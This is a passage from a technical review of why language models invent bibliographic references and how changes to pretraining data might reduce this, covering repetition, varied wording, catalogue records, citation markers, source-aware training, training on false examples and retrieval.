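The direction of the question also matters. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Calderon and colleagues describe this "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice tests the reversed questions were no harder, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

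This could affect references badly. A bibliography entry usually lists authors, then title, then journal, and only the title states the topic. Someone who asks for papers on a topic is therefore starting from information that comes after the authors' names. Allen-Zhu and Li also note that if every copy of a fact has the same wording, a model can memorise it word for word and yet be almost unable to use it in answers. Their main experiments avoided this by describing each person in many different ways. References appear in a few standard styles, almost always with the same parts in a similar order, so they are closer to the case in which recall failed.

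However, Calderon and colleagues' percentages don't apply to references. Even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages cover fairly prominent subjects compared with a paper that has five citations. Each answer is also a single name, date or place, while a reference has several parts. And a passage of around 100 words may help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

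In Bojie Li's tests, step-by-step reasoning helped most with questions of medium difficulty and not at all with the hardest. So the model probably hasn't stored the most obscure facts.

### How to tell the causes apart

Researchers could test a base model on works whose references appear in its corpus. For each work, they would compare the probability that the model gives to the real reference with the probabilities of close fakes. They would then ask for the work in different ways, starting with only the topic and adding more of the title. They could also train versions of the model on slightly different corpora. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

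| Test | Too little room | Too few exposures | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the real reference with close fakes | Many fakes score as high | Many fakes score as high | The real one scores clearly higher |
| Give half the title as well as the topic | Helps little | Helps little | Helps a great deal |
| Remove other facts, with exposures unchanged | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |
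| Rewrite the reference in varied ways, with exposures unchanged | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |

The pattern won't be as clear in practice, because half a title also makes the rest easier to guess. The fake references would also need plausible authors and journals, because otherwise the model may reject them without having stored the real reference.

Testing models of different sizes would also help, but if larger models made fewer errors, that wouldn't by itself prove that the smaller ones lacked room. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Tirumala and colleagues that larger models memorise their training data faster, so they may need fewer exposures to it. Naser found that the larger model in each of two families invented fewer references, which fits either explanation.

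The shape of the curve would be more informative. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with 1,000 exposures per fact, models learned nearly everything as long as the facts came to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. If room is the limit, errors on well-repeated references should disappear once a model is large enough for all the facts it has to store, and return if researchers add more facts. If exposures are the limit, adding facts should make little difference.

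If recall is the limit, a larger model should distinguish real references from fakes almost perfectly but still invent some when given only a topic. Google's Gemma 3 models show a similar pattern for Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues found that, between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

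In one of the mistakes Niimi recorded, GPT-4.1 had already written the correct title and first author of the "Mega" paper but still made up the venue and page numbers. The title and author were about as good a cue as a bibliography would give, so the error looks like missing information, whether because the model had too little room or because the details appeared too few times in its training data. An entirely invented title, written in response to a topic, is much more ambiguous, since the model never had the real title as a cue.

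## Could better selection and repetition of training data reduce invented references?

Changes to the training data would probably reduce invented references, although the evidence comes from other kinds of facts. Small models learn several times as many biographies or Wikipedia facts when researchers repeat them, reword them or remove some of the other training text. Repeating a record of every citable work 100 times would add about 8% to a large training run. The main worry is that learning more references might also lead a model to invent more of them on subjects the records don't cover.

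### Keeping reference lists and adding catalogue records

The simplest change is to stop deleting bibliographies. *Olmo 3*'s PDFs may contain 1.3 billion references, which at 50 tokens each would take up 65 billion tokens, or about 1% of its training text. Journals use different citation styles, so copies of the same reference would also vary a little. But bibliographies repeat works in proportion to how often people cite them. Training data could gain thousands of copies of the reference for a paper with 10,000 citations but none for an uncited paper, so the works that models most often get wrong would benefit least.

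A catalogue such as OpenAlex or Crossref could fill that gap. A program would turn each record into a line of text and add it to the corpus, so that every work appears at least a set number of times.

A nearly complete catalogue would also supply works that never appeared in the corpus, which duplicating existing references can't do. Kalai and Vempala use the monofact rate to estimate how much is missing from a corpus, which works only if the documents are independent. If a developer duplicated every reference that appeared once, the monofact rate would fall to zero even though the same works would still be missing.

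The closest experiment used biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mix of 90% general text and 10% Wikipedia biographies, which covered 275,000 people. They then replaced some of the biographical text with compact records that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation.

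When the records totalled a tenth of the biographies' length, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At three-tenths, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. The model kept its general ability, partly because the researchers stopped training if its predictions of ordinary text became noticeably worse. A catalogue record is similar, but it has more fields to learn and its title is much longer than an occupation.

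Inserting the same sentence too often may do harm. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, took 28,108 facts from the database Wikidata, such as the material a bottle is made of, and turned them into sentences with fixed templates. They removed paragraphs that already contained these facts from educational web text, which left 58 billion tokens, and inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times. They pretrained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters on the result and gave them a multiple-choice test. Scores rose and then fell, following a curve of the form:

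score = a × Fᵇ × e^(−cF)

F is the number of insertions, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at F = b/c. Models given far more insertions than that did worse than models given none. The peak came at fewer insertions for larger models and at more insertions for larger corpora.

It isn't clear why scores fell, but the fixed templates may be the cause. The capacity experiments in the previous section repeated facts 1,000 times in varied wording without a similar collapse.

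A multiple-choice test may also make facts look better learned than they are. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models need fewer exposures to recognise a fact than to state it. A model could therefore pick the right journal from four options and still invent one when writing the reference.

### Removing invented references

Developers could also check every reference in the corpus against a catalogue and delete those that have no match. Otherwise, models may learn references that other models invented as though they were real.

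Some indirect evidence suggests that invented references get repeated. Yin's team estimates that most of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version, so the same invented reference can appear at least twice. Models can also invent the same reference independently. In Naser's audit, 4.4% of the titles that three or more models produced matched no real work. The wrong title for "AugMix" appeared in 16 papers, though no language model was involved. These cases don't show how often authors copy an invented reference from someone else's paper.

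Filtering would delete some real references, because catalogues are incomplete and references contain typing errors. The index that Yin's team used failed to match 4.9% of references before further cleaning. If a filter with that failure rate deleted every unmatched reference from arXiv papers, where about 0.39% of references were hallucinated by August 2025, it would remove about 12 other references for each hallucinated one. Many would be to obscure books and journals, where losing exposures does the most harm because the training data contains so few. Searching several catalogues would reduce these losses, as would checking only documents written since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

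*SynthSentry* (2026) gives a small example of the same risk. The researchers mixed text containing eight made-up facts with a larger amount of unwanted synthetic text, divided the mixture into 37 pieces, and deleted the pieces that a detector found most suspicious. They expected the deletions to improve recall of the facts. But the model had learned nearly all of them before any deletions, and recall fell once the filter removed more than the unwanted share of the text. The unwanted text wasn't made of false references, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much harm those do.

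For now, filtering invented references out of training data would probably do little to stop models inventing more. Invented references can have made up only a tiny part of the text available when the models in the *GHOSTCITE* audit were trained, yet half of the references those models produced failed the check. Kalai and Vempala's theorem also assumes a corpus with no falsehoods, so removing them would not prevent the hallucination it predicts. Filtering would be more useful for keeping the problem from growing as more machine-written papers enter training data.

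### Repeating some references more than others

Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by repeating a small part of the training data. They fine-tuned the language model T5-Small on 10,000 invented biographies with a monofact rate of 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through, they began showing the model a random 5% of the biographies ten times as often. The share of false statements in its unprompted writing fell by about 40%. Its calibration got worse because it gave the repeated biographies too much probability.

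This may work because the model writes more often about the people whose biographies are given extra weight. If 5 biographies in every 100 count ten times, they make up 50 of 145 examples, or about a third. If the model then writes about these people a third of the time and makes no mistakes about them, its hallucination rate will fall by a third even if it has learned nothing more about anyone else. That would account for most of the improvement.

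A model trained this way on references might repeatedly recommend the same few works. Someone asking about a rare disease would gain nothing from a model that is more likely to cite famous machine learning papers. Miao and Kearns warn of a similar bias and recall "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one feature inside it. When Miao and Kearns gave T5-Small a name and asked for a detail, its accuracy stayed roughly the same after the repetition, while a model trained without repetition kept improving.

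The results also depend on the type of model. Repeating examples late in training made GPT-2, which has the same basic design as most current language models, hallucinate more. Repeating them early reduced its hallucination rate by 8–10%, and repeating them at both stages made no difference. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* also reports tests on bigram models, in which repeating about 6% of the examples halved hallucination in some cases. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes a replication of the bigram test in which hallucination fell only modestly, and more repetition didn't always reduce it further.

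Miao and Kearns randomly chose which examples to repeat. They suspect that repeating monofacts would work better, because a model has already learned the common facts, but they didn't test this. For references, a developer could count how often each work appears in the corpus and add catalogue records for rare works until each reaches a target count. This would spread probability over more works instead of concentrating it on a few, so we can't predict its effect from Miao and Kearns's results.

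### Changing the wording and order

Rewording seems to have a much larger effect on recall. Allen-Zhu and Li created 100,000 imaginary people and pretrained small models on one six-sentence biography of each. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could recite the biographies but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Models pretrained on five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly. With only one biography per person, larger models and longer training did not solve the problem.

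Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity to find out why. A model trained on one fixed biography per person tied each detail to all the words that came before it. If the employer always followed the birthplace and university, the model could produce the employer only after writing those. When the biographies varied, the model tied nearly every detail directly to the person's name, so it could produce the detail from a question containing the name.

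Bibliography entries, with their nearly fixed order, have the same weakness. Catalogue records could put the parts in different orders:

- Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005), "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis"
- "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee, 2005
- On RFM analysis and customer lifetime value: a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis"

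A hundred varied copies need few more tokens than a hundred identical ones. A program can also rearrange the fields, avoiding the errors a language model might introduce. Only the last version also needs a topic, which the program could take from the catalogue's subject labels or the abstract.

When Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, the models also answered more questions about everyone else. References to famous papers already vary more than references to obscure ones, so models may get some of this benefit today. If so, a developer might not have to reword all 250 million records.

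These results come from biographies, and every question had a single answer, whereas a request for papers on a topic may have hundreds. The models also needed some fine-tuning on questions before Allen-Zhu and Li could test them. In another version of the experiment, they put the questions into pretraining along with a single biography of each person, and the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about people whose questions it hadn't seen. Questions about the literature could go into pretraining in the same way, although this starts to look like post-training moved to an earlier stage.

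### Study material written by a model

A developer can also have a model write notes, questions and explanations about each source. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to suggest ways to study a document, such as making a timeline or linking a new fact to familiar ones. The model then applied each suggestion to the document, and the researchers used the results as training text.

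They compared this with simpler methods by training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the Wikipedia articles that 3,449 difficult questions were based on. Each method used about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
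| Active Reading aimed at quiz questions | 66.3% |

The last score slightly exceeds the original model's 65.9% when given the relevant article. Paraphrases stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to paraphrase an article. Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's success to its greater variety. The generated questions covered the answers at least as well as Active Reading did, so coverage alone can't explain the difference.

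The method gives smaller gains on a larger body of knowledge. Lin and colleagues generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, mixed them with 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and trained the model on the mixture four times, for 8 trillion tokens in total. The model's score on a broader set of hard questions rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, but more than three-quarters of its answers were still wrong.

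The method uses about 167,000 tokens per article. At that rate, 250 million works would need 42 trillion tokens for a single pass. A million works would need 167 billion, which is feasible. But bibliographic details are so brief that study notes may add little beyond the same details in a different order. Notes based on abstracts might be more useful for connecting papers with topics.

### Leaving other text out

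Repeating facts more often doesn't help if a model uses its capacity for something else. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mix of web text and biographies of 320,000 imaginary people. The model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the tokens, and accuracy started to climb only above 30%. Longer training didn't remove this threshold. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

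They explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. If web text reduces the loss more for the space it takes, the model leaves out all the biographies, and a small increase in their share can suddenly make them worth storing. For a model of size M, the theory predicts that a fact must make up at least this share of the training text:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Experiments gave an exponent of about 1.15 for the whole expression, close to the 1.28 the theory predicted. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer.

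Below the threshold, a developer can raise the frequency of some facts by dropping others. Gu and colleagues trained a model of 410 million parameters on biographies of 1.28 million people, and it learned almost nothing. When they kept a random half of the biographies and the same total amount of biographical text, the model got 37.5% of all the facts right, counting those about the people left out. Keeping 56.25% of the biographies raised this to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% brought it back to nearly zero. A developer who tries to cover slightly too many references could therefore end up with a model that learns hardly any of them.

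*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) uses the training loss to choose which training data to drop. The method limits the number of facts in the corpus and evens out how often the remaining ones appear. A model of 110 million parameters trained on the selected Wikipedia text memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as one trained in the standard way, matching a model with ten times as many parameters trained on all the text. The larger model therefore memorised only 1.3 times as many facts as the small model with standard training, which suggests that something besides lack of capacity limited it.

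Mentions could be spread more evenly in the invented corpus of 10 million works from earlier. Cutting the 2 million well-known works from 40 mentions each to 20 would free 40 million mentions, enough to give each of the other 8 million works five more. The less-known works would then have ten mentions each and the obscure ones six, and the corpus would be no larger. But the well-known works would lose some of their varied wording, and ten mentions may still be too few.

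Pruning also means choosing which works the model won't learn, and these could include most of the literature in a small field. But Guo and Li's analysis implied that a model that retains only half the literature can produce far fewer false references than one that retains all of it vaguely.

Labeling useful documents may achieve some of the same effect without deleting anything. In the capacity experiments described earlier, random junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. When the researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful document, the reduction was only a factor of two. With 300 exposures and the token, the models stored as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk. The models learned from the text alone to prioritize storing facts from documents that began with the token.

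The researchers suggest putting website names such as "wikipedia.org" at the start of training text, so a developer could begin each catalogue record with "openalex.org". The junk in that experiment consisted of facts that rarely recurred. When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 biographies, it didn't reduce capacity at all. Trimming repeated references to famous papers would therefore save training tokens but probably wouldn't free much capacity in the model.

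### What it would cost

Suppose a catalogue record takes 50 tokens and a developer wants 100 exposures to each of 250 million works:

250 million × 50 × 100 = 1.25 trillion tokens

The table compares this and some shorter lists with the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest *K2-Horizon* model.

| Works | Exposures each | Tokens | Compared with the *K2-Horizon* corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
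| 250 million | 100 | 1.25 trillion | 8.3% |
| 250 million | 10 | 125 billion | 0.8% |
| 10 million most cited | 100 | 50 billion | 0.3% |
| 10 million most cited | 1,000 | 500 billion | 3.3% |

The full version is expensive but possible, since its size is close to the trillion tokens that Lin and colleagues generated for Wikipedia alone. In Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model, general ability fell by an unacceptable amount (just over 2%) only when biographies reached 30% of the mix. Catalogue records would make up a far smaller share here.

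Adding the site label to records could determine whether the full catalogue of references fits in a model. If the model saw each record 100 times amid junk, it would need the trillion parameters calculated earlier without labels, but only about 100 billion with them. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 375 billion. These figures extrapolate far from results on small models, and most of a real corpus isn't random junk.

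Small experiments also can't settle whether 100 exposures would be enough in such a large corpus. The model with 70 million parameters began to learn biographies when each appeared about 300 times in 32 billion tokens. Extending this to 375 billion parameters with the measured exponent of 1.15 gives a threshold of only about 7 appearances in 15.1 trillion tokens. But the threshold fell more slowly between Gu and colleagues' 70-million and 410-million-parameter models, and extending that trend gives a threshold of hundreds of appearances.

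Limiting the list to the 10 million most cited works would take much less compute. Storing these works would take about 2 billion bits, or 1 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. But models already do best on highly cited papers, and a ranking by citations would leave out almost all recent works, for which Naser found failure rates of 74%. It would be better to repeat recent works and those with a moderate number of citations, and to skip papers that already appear hundreds of times in the corpus. Giving all 250 million works ten copies looks inefficient, since ten may fall below the threshold for nearly every one of them.

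The developer would also have to decide when to add the records. *The Future of Facts* suggests that if developers order training data by time, models may partly forget facts from the early stages and retain later ones better. That favours adding the records during mid-training. But GPT-2 hallucinated more after repetition late in training, so the evidence on timing is mixed.

### Could more references lead to more invention?

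A model trained on hundreds of millions of references gets a lot of practice writing them. If someone asks about a subject those references don't cover, the model might produce a convincing fake more readily than it would have without that training. Xu and colleagues' work on rules and facts describes hallucination as an "unwanted generalization" of confidence from facts a model has seen to falsehoods it hasn't.

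Part of this worry seems exaggerated. Models already write references in perfect form, so more practice can't improve the form much. But it could make a base model write references more often. If references rose from 1% to 9% of the training text, a base model writing freely would produce about nine times as many. Even if the share of false ones halved, there would be 4.5 times as many false references. This matters less to someone who has asked for references, because the model will write them either way and only the share of false ones counts.

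How the added records affect that share depends on how much room the model has for them. The model in the earlier example had only 20 bits for each of 250 million works, too few to rule out every false reference. With 10 million works, it would have 500 bits for each, more than enough to store each one in full. Overfilling the model could therefore make it invent more references, even on subjects that the records cover. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in artificial data. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest falsehoods when a moderate proportion of the facts followed from rules, and adding more such facts could make the models worse at telling the arbitrary facts from false versions.

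The most direct evidence for caution comes from experiments by Lin and colleagues. When the researchers added study material for 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the model answered far fewer of the original questions, even though the larger set still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. Some of the weaker models gave wrong answers that looked right. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year, an error much like attaching a real author to the wrong paper.

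They largely solved this by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and adding more ordinary text. The model then recovered its score on the original questions, even when their articles made up only 2.5% of the training data. This suggests the damage depended on how the researchers trained the model, rather than on the added material using up its capacity. The result favours spreading catalogue records through a large corpus over adding them in a short, concentrated phase at the end of training. Lin and colleagues also cite work by Zorik Gekhman and others, who found that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning can increase hallucination.

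None of these tests covered subjects missing from the added material. Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity result is encouraging, but the people whose facts became easier to recall were in the training text. If the training text contains no work on a subject, better recall can't help, and the model can avoid inventing a reference only by not giving one.

An experiment could separate the effect of learning what references look like from the effect of learning true ones. Researchers would divide topics at random into two halves and train three versions of a model on the same corpus, adding different text to each. The first version would get real catalogue records for one half of the topics. The second would get the same records with the titles, authors and journals shuffled among them, so that the format stayed the same but the references were false. The third would get an equal amount of ordinary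 text. They would then ask all three versions for references on the other half of the topics.

Researchers should repeat this experiment with models of several sizes. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall improves with both model size and the frequency of a topic, but notes that only controlled pretraining that varies frequency independently of size could show that frequency is a cause. If the first two versions invented more references than the third, the cause would be practice with the form of references, and a catalogue would need some way to teach the model what it doesn't know. If only the second did, the shuffled pairings would be the likelier cause, and the objection to adding real records would be much weaker.

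## Could source labels, false examples or an external memory do better?

Besides changing the text a model reads, developers can change the task it learns from that text, or give it an external memory, separate from its ordinary parameters, for storing references. An external memory looks the most promising for little-cited works, because the model could copy a reference instead of memorising it. But researchers have tested such memories on other kinds of facts, not on references. They have tested two other methods on scholarly papers, and in realistic tests the best models named the right paper less than 40% of the time.

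### Putting the reference where the author cites it

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five scientific models from Meta that learned to cite during pretraining. They ranged from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Their training corpus contained 106 billion tokens, mostly from 48 million papers and abstracts, and they were trained on it for about four passes.

Most developers delete references, but Taylor's team moved them into the running text. A program replaced each in-text citation with the cited paper's title and first author's surname, placed between special opening and closing markers. In one paper, for example, the words "long short-term memory" are followed by the opening marker, the title "Long Short-Term Memory", the name Hochreiter and the closing marker.

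Unlike a bibliography entry, Galactica's training text describes the topic before giving a paper's title, so the model has to predict the title from the description. This order suits someone who wants papers on a topic. To get a citation, a user ends the prompt with the marker that opens one.

Taylor and colleagues ran three tests. In two, they asked the model for the paper that introduced a concept, such as the image-recognition method ResNet. In the third, they gave it a passage from an arXiv paper it had not been trained on and asked which work the author cited next.

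| System | Machine-learning concepts (644) | Other concepts (110) | Passages from papers (1,869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |

The largest model was wrong about 63% of the passages, but the scores don't show how many of those wrong answers were made up and how many were real papers. Several real papers might suit the same sentence, and the test accepts only the one the author chose.

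The smaller models were biased towards well-known papers. Taylor and colleagues counted how often each predicted paper appeared in the corpus and compared these counts with those for the papers that authors actually cited. The two distributions became more alike as the models grew, but even the largest model was biased towards well-known papers.

Galactica did much worse in a later test, reported in *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024). The 6.7-billion-parameter version had the right paper among its first ten suggestions in 4.1% of computer science cases, compared with 19.4% for keyword search. In the group with a citation count of zero, the figures were 0.3% and 38.2%. Keyword search may have had a smaller collection to choose from than in Meta's test, which would make its task easier. Galactica also has to write titles from memory, so it can suggest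 papers that don't exist, which a search engine can't do.

Galactica learned to cite without instruction tuning. Taylor's team did mix example tasks, such as questions with answers, into the corpus, but these made up only 0.3% of the tokens and the main types did not include citing. This makes Galactica the closest thing to a test of Kalai and Vempala's suggestion. However, the published comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same papers without the markers, so we can't tell from it how much the markers helped. The format also leaves out co-authors, journals and page numbers, so it wouldn't help the model get those right.

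### Linking a fact to its source

Galactica learned which paper an author would cite. A related idea is to teach a model which of its training documents a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave every document in the training corpus a unique identifier. For example, a training item might be a short biography of an invented person followed by the biography's identifier.

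After pretraining, Khalifa's team used instruction tuning on some of the documents to teach the model to answer a question and give the code of the source document. They tested it on the other documents, which it had seen only in pretraining. If it gave the correct code for one of these, it had learned the link between the document and its code in pretraining, but it needed instruction tuning to use that link in an answer.

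Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cite Pretrain* that those biographies were uniform and that each fact had a single source. They tried the same approach on real documents, continuing to pretrain existing models on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages and arXiv papers, plus some invented documents. They used titles as identifiers because models learned these more easily than numbers.

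Adding the title after each chunk of text, which they call passive indexing, barely worked. Their alternative, active indexing, has a language model write two kinds of exercise about each document. For the 2005 paper on iso-value curves, these could look like this:

- **From source to fact:** "What does 'RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis' use to relate buying habits to customer value?" The answer explains the curves.
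- **From fact to source:** "How can a firm relate customers' buying habits to their future value?" The answer explains the curves and then gives the paper's title.

For the second kind, Huang's team combined passages from two to four documents, so the model also had to practise attaching the right title to each statement. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's citations matched the correct arXiv paper on 1,000 questions about 300 papers.

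| Continued pretraining | Correct citations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Title after each chunk | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 2.5% |
| Source-to-fact exercises | 23.6% |
| Fact-to-source exercises | 30.8% |
| Both kinds | 32.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best, with 39.3%. Compared with passive indexing, both kinds of exercise together hardly improved Qwen's answers (from 65.7% to 66.6%), so it had mainly become better at naming sources.

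Another test on the invented documents helps explain why. When Huang's team gave a model a whole document and asked for its title, more repetition under passive indexing raised accuracy from 27.0% to 74.6%. When they gave it only a question and its own answer, more repetition lowered accuracy from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second. As with the reworded biographies in the previous section, the model needed varied training examples before it could use what it had stored.

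All these versions had the same instruction tuning, on about 5,000 examples, so the difference between 2.4% and 32.6% comes from the continued pretraining. But the exercises look like instruction data, so in effect Huang's team moved some post-training to an earlier stage and kept the rest.

The exercises were also seven times as long as the original text. At that ratio, a 5,000-token paper would need 35,000 tokens of exercises, and 250 million papers would need almost 9 trillion, more than half of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining corpus. Exercises based on abstracts would need far fewer tokens and wouldn't require access to full texts, many of which are behind paywalls.

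Another risk is that the model writing the exercises makes mistakes. One example in *Cite Pretrain* concerns Jack Arnold, who directed episodes of the television series "Alias Smith and Jones". The generated answer places the series in the 1950s, but it began in 1971. A model trained on this exercise would practise giving a false date with a real source.

### Allowing only real titles

Huang and colleagues' models could not invent a title, because at each step the program that generated their citations ruled out any token that didn't continue a title in the corpus. If GPT-4.1 had worked this way, it could not have continued "RFM and CLV: Using" with "Customer Data". If only one title in the corpus began with "RFM and CLV: Using", GPT-4.1 would have had to continue with "iso-value curves".

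This rule can prevent hallucinated titles in any model, however it was pretrained. But it applies when the model is used, so it isn't a change to pretraining. Instead of inventing a title, the model may also cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. When asked about Boston's efforts to widen access to technology, one of Huang's models cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", a real document with a plausible title that did not contain the fact.

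*Cite Pretrain* therefore measures how often a model picks the right source, and gives little evidence of how often it would make one up if it could write freely. GPT-4.1, which could write freely, scored 93% for its answers to the same questions and 0% for its citations. Only the paper a question came from counted as correct, so some of GPT-4.1's citations may have been to other real papers.

### Training against likely falsehoods

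None of these methods shows a model a false reference and marks it as false. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) do this for simpler facts in *PretrainRL*. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus mentions one brand's red shoes 1,000 times more often than another brand's blue shoes, a model may learn to write "red" after "shoes are", whatever the brand.

They first find out what the model gets wrong by asking it questions and collecting up to 50 answers to each with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at once. For "What is Yungay the capital of?", the correct answer, Yungay Province, came 29th. For each type of question, they gather the 20 most frequent wrong answers. Each training item then pairs a question and its true answer with the same question and one of these wrong answers.

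The training loss has two parts. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the true answer. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use in post-training:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(true) / p₀(true)) − log(p(false) / p₀(false))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, β is a constant (0.1 in the experiments), and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the true answer's probability rises relative to the false one's, even if both probabilities fall. For example, the loss falls if the true answer's probability halves while the false answer's drops to a hundredth of what it was. The ordinary loss corrects this by raising the true answer's probability.

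The next table gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure people, places and works. The middle column shows results for models that Liu's team trained on the same facts without the false answers.

| Base model | Before | Next-token training only | With false examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

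Qwen3-14B improved the most, from 19.4% to 63.4%. With DPO alone, Qwen3-4B fell to 9.7%. For the two smaller Qwen models, about two-thirds of the gain came from training on the true answers and the rest from the false examples. Llama's fall in the middle column is hard to explain, because the same treatment nearly doubled its score on another dataset, drawn from Wikidata.

Accuracy also rose on that dataset (from 20.7% to 46.2% for Qwen3-4B) and on a third, EntityQuestions (from 16.4% to 28.2%). The paper gives the size of EntityQuestions as 17,000, 170,000 and more than 1.75 million questions in different places, so the scale of that test is unclear. The training facts came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the gains seem to show how well the models learned those facts. They don't show that the models became more accurate about anything else. General ability changed unevenly.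 Qwen3-4B lost 5.7 percentage points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and gained 2.8 on one of two mathematics tests.

### Is this still pretraining?

Liu and colleagues call their method pretraining because they apply it to base models and use it to teach facts, whereas post-training mostly shapes how a model answers. But the method trains on preferences, which makes it post-training by the definition in the first section. It also can't be used from the start of pretraining, because it needs a model that has already learned enough to make likely mistakes.

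On PopQA, their method improved the base version of Qwen3-4B by 24.6 points and the instruction-tuned version by 22.5. If the method works almost as well after instruction tuning, its success doesn't show that developers need to correct falsehoods in pretraining. The middle column of the table, in which the models only predicted tokens in true statements, is better evidence for changing pretraining itself.

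### Invented references as false examples

A developer could adapt this method to references by asking a base model for papers and checking the answers against a catalogue. The invented RFM article would then become a false example. Given "Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005), RFM and CLV: Using", the model would learn to prefer "iso-value curves for customer base analysis" to "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The prompt would need enough detail to leave only one right answer.

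Titles are a harder case than the facts Liu's team used. Twenty wrong answers may cover most of a model's mistakes about which country a town is in. But if a title has a thousand plausible false endings, training that makes five of them unlikely still leaves 995. Training on many examples might teach the model to pay closer attention to the authors and year, but nobody has tested this.

Journals and authors look more suitable for false examples, since a few famous ones probably account for many of the errors. Yin's team found that the real researchers named in invented references tend to be unusually prolific. The developer could give the model a correct title, have it fill in the journal, and use the most common wrong answers as false examples. This would mainly reduce references that are only partly wrong.

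The number of examples is manageable. Five pairs for each of 250 million works, at 100 tokens a pair, would take 125 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the *K2-Horizon* corpus. The developer would also have to generate and check the guesses. Gaps in the catalogue would do more damage here than when filtering a corpus, because the developer would be training the model to avoid works that exist. And if the model has too little capacity, false examples can't add more, as Guo and Li's tests with random strings suggest.

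### Letting the model look references up

An external memory addresses the shortage of room in the model more directly. If a catalogue record takes about 200 bytes, records of 250 million works would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The model would only need to learn how to find and copy the records.

RETRO, a design DeepMind published in 2021, is an early example. A program cuts the training text into short chunks and searches a large database for passages that resemble each one. The model can read those passages while it predicts the next chunk. If a chunk discussed RFM analysis, the search might return a bibliography containing the 2005 paper, and the model could copy the title. RETRO learns to use retrieved passages during pretraining, unlike a finished model that has a search engine attached later. Taylor and colleagues note that models like RETRO need less capacity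 but depend on a separate retrieval system. They expected that larger models would probably still need retrieval for very detailed facts.

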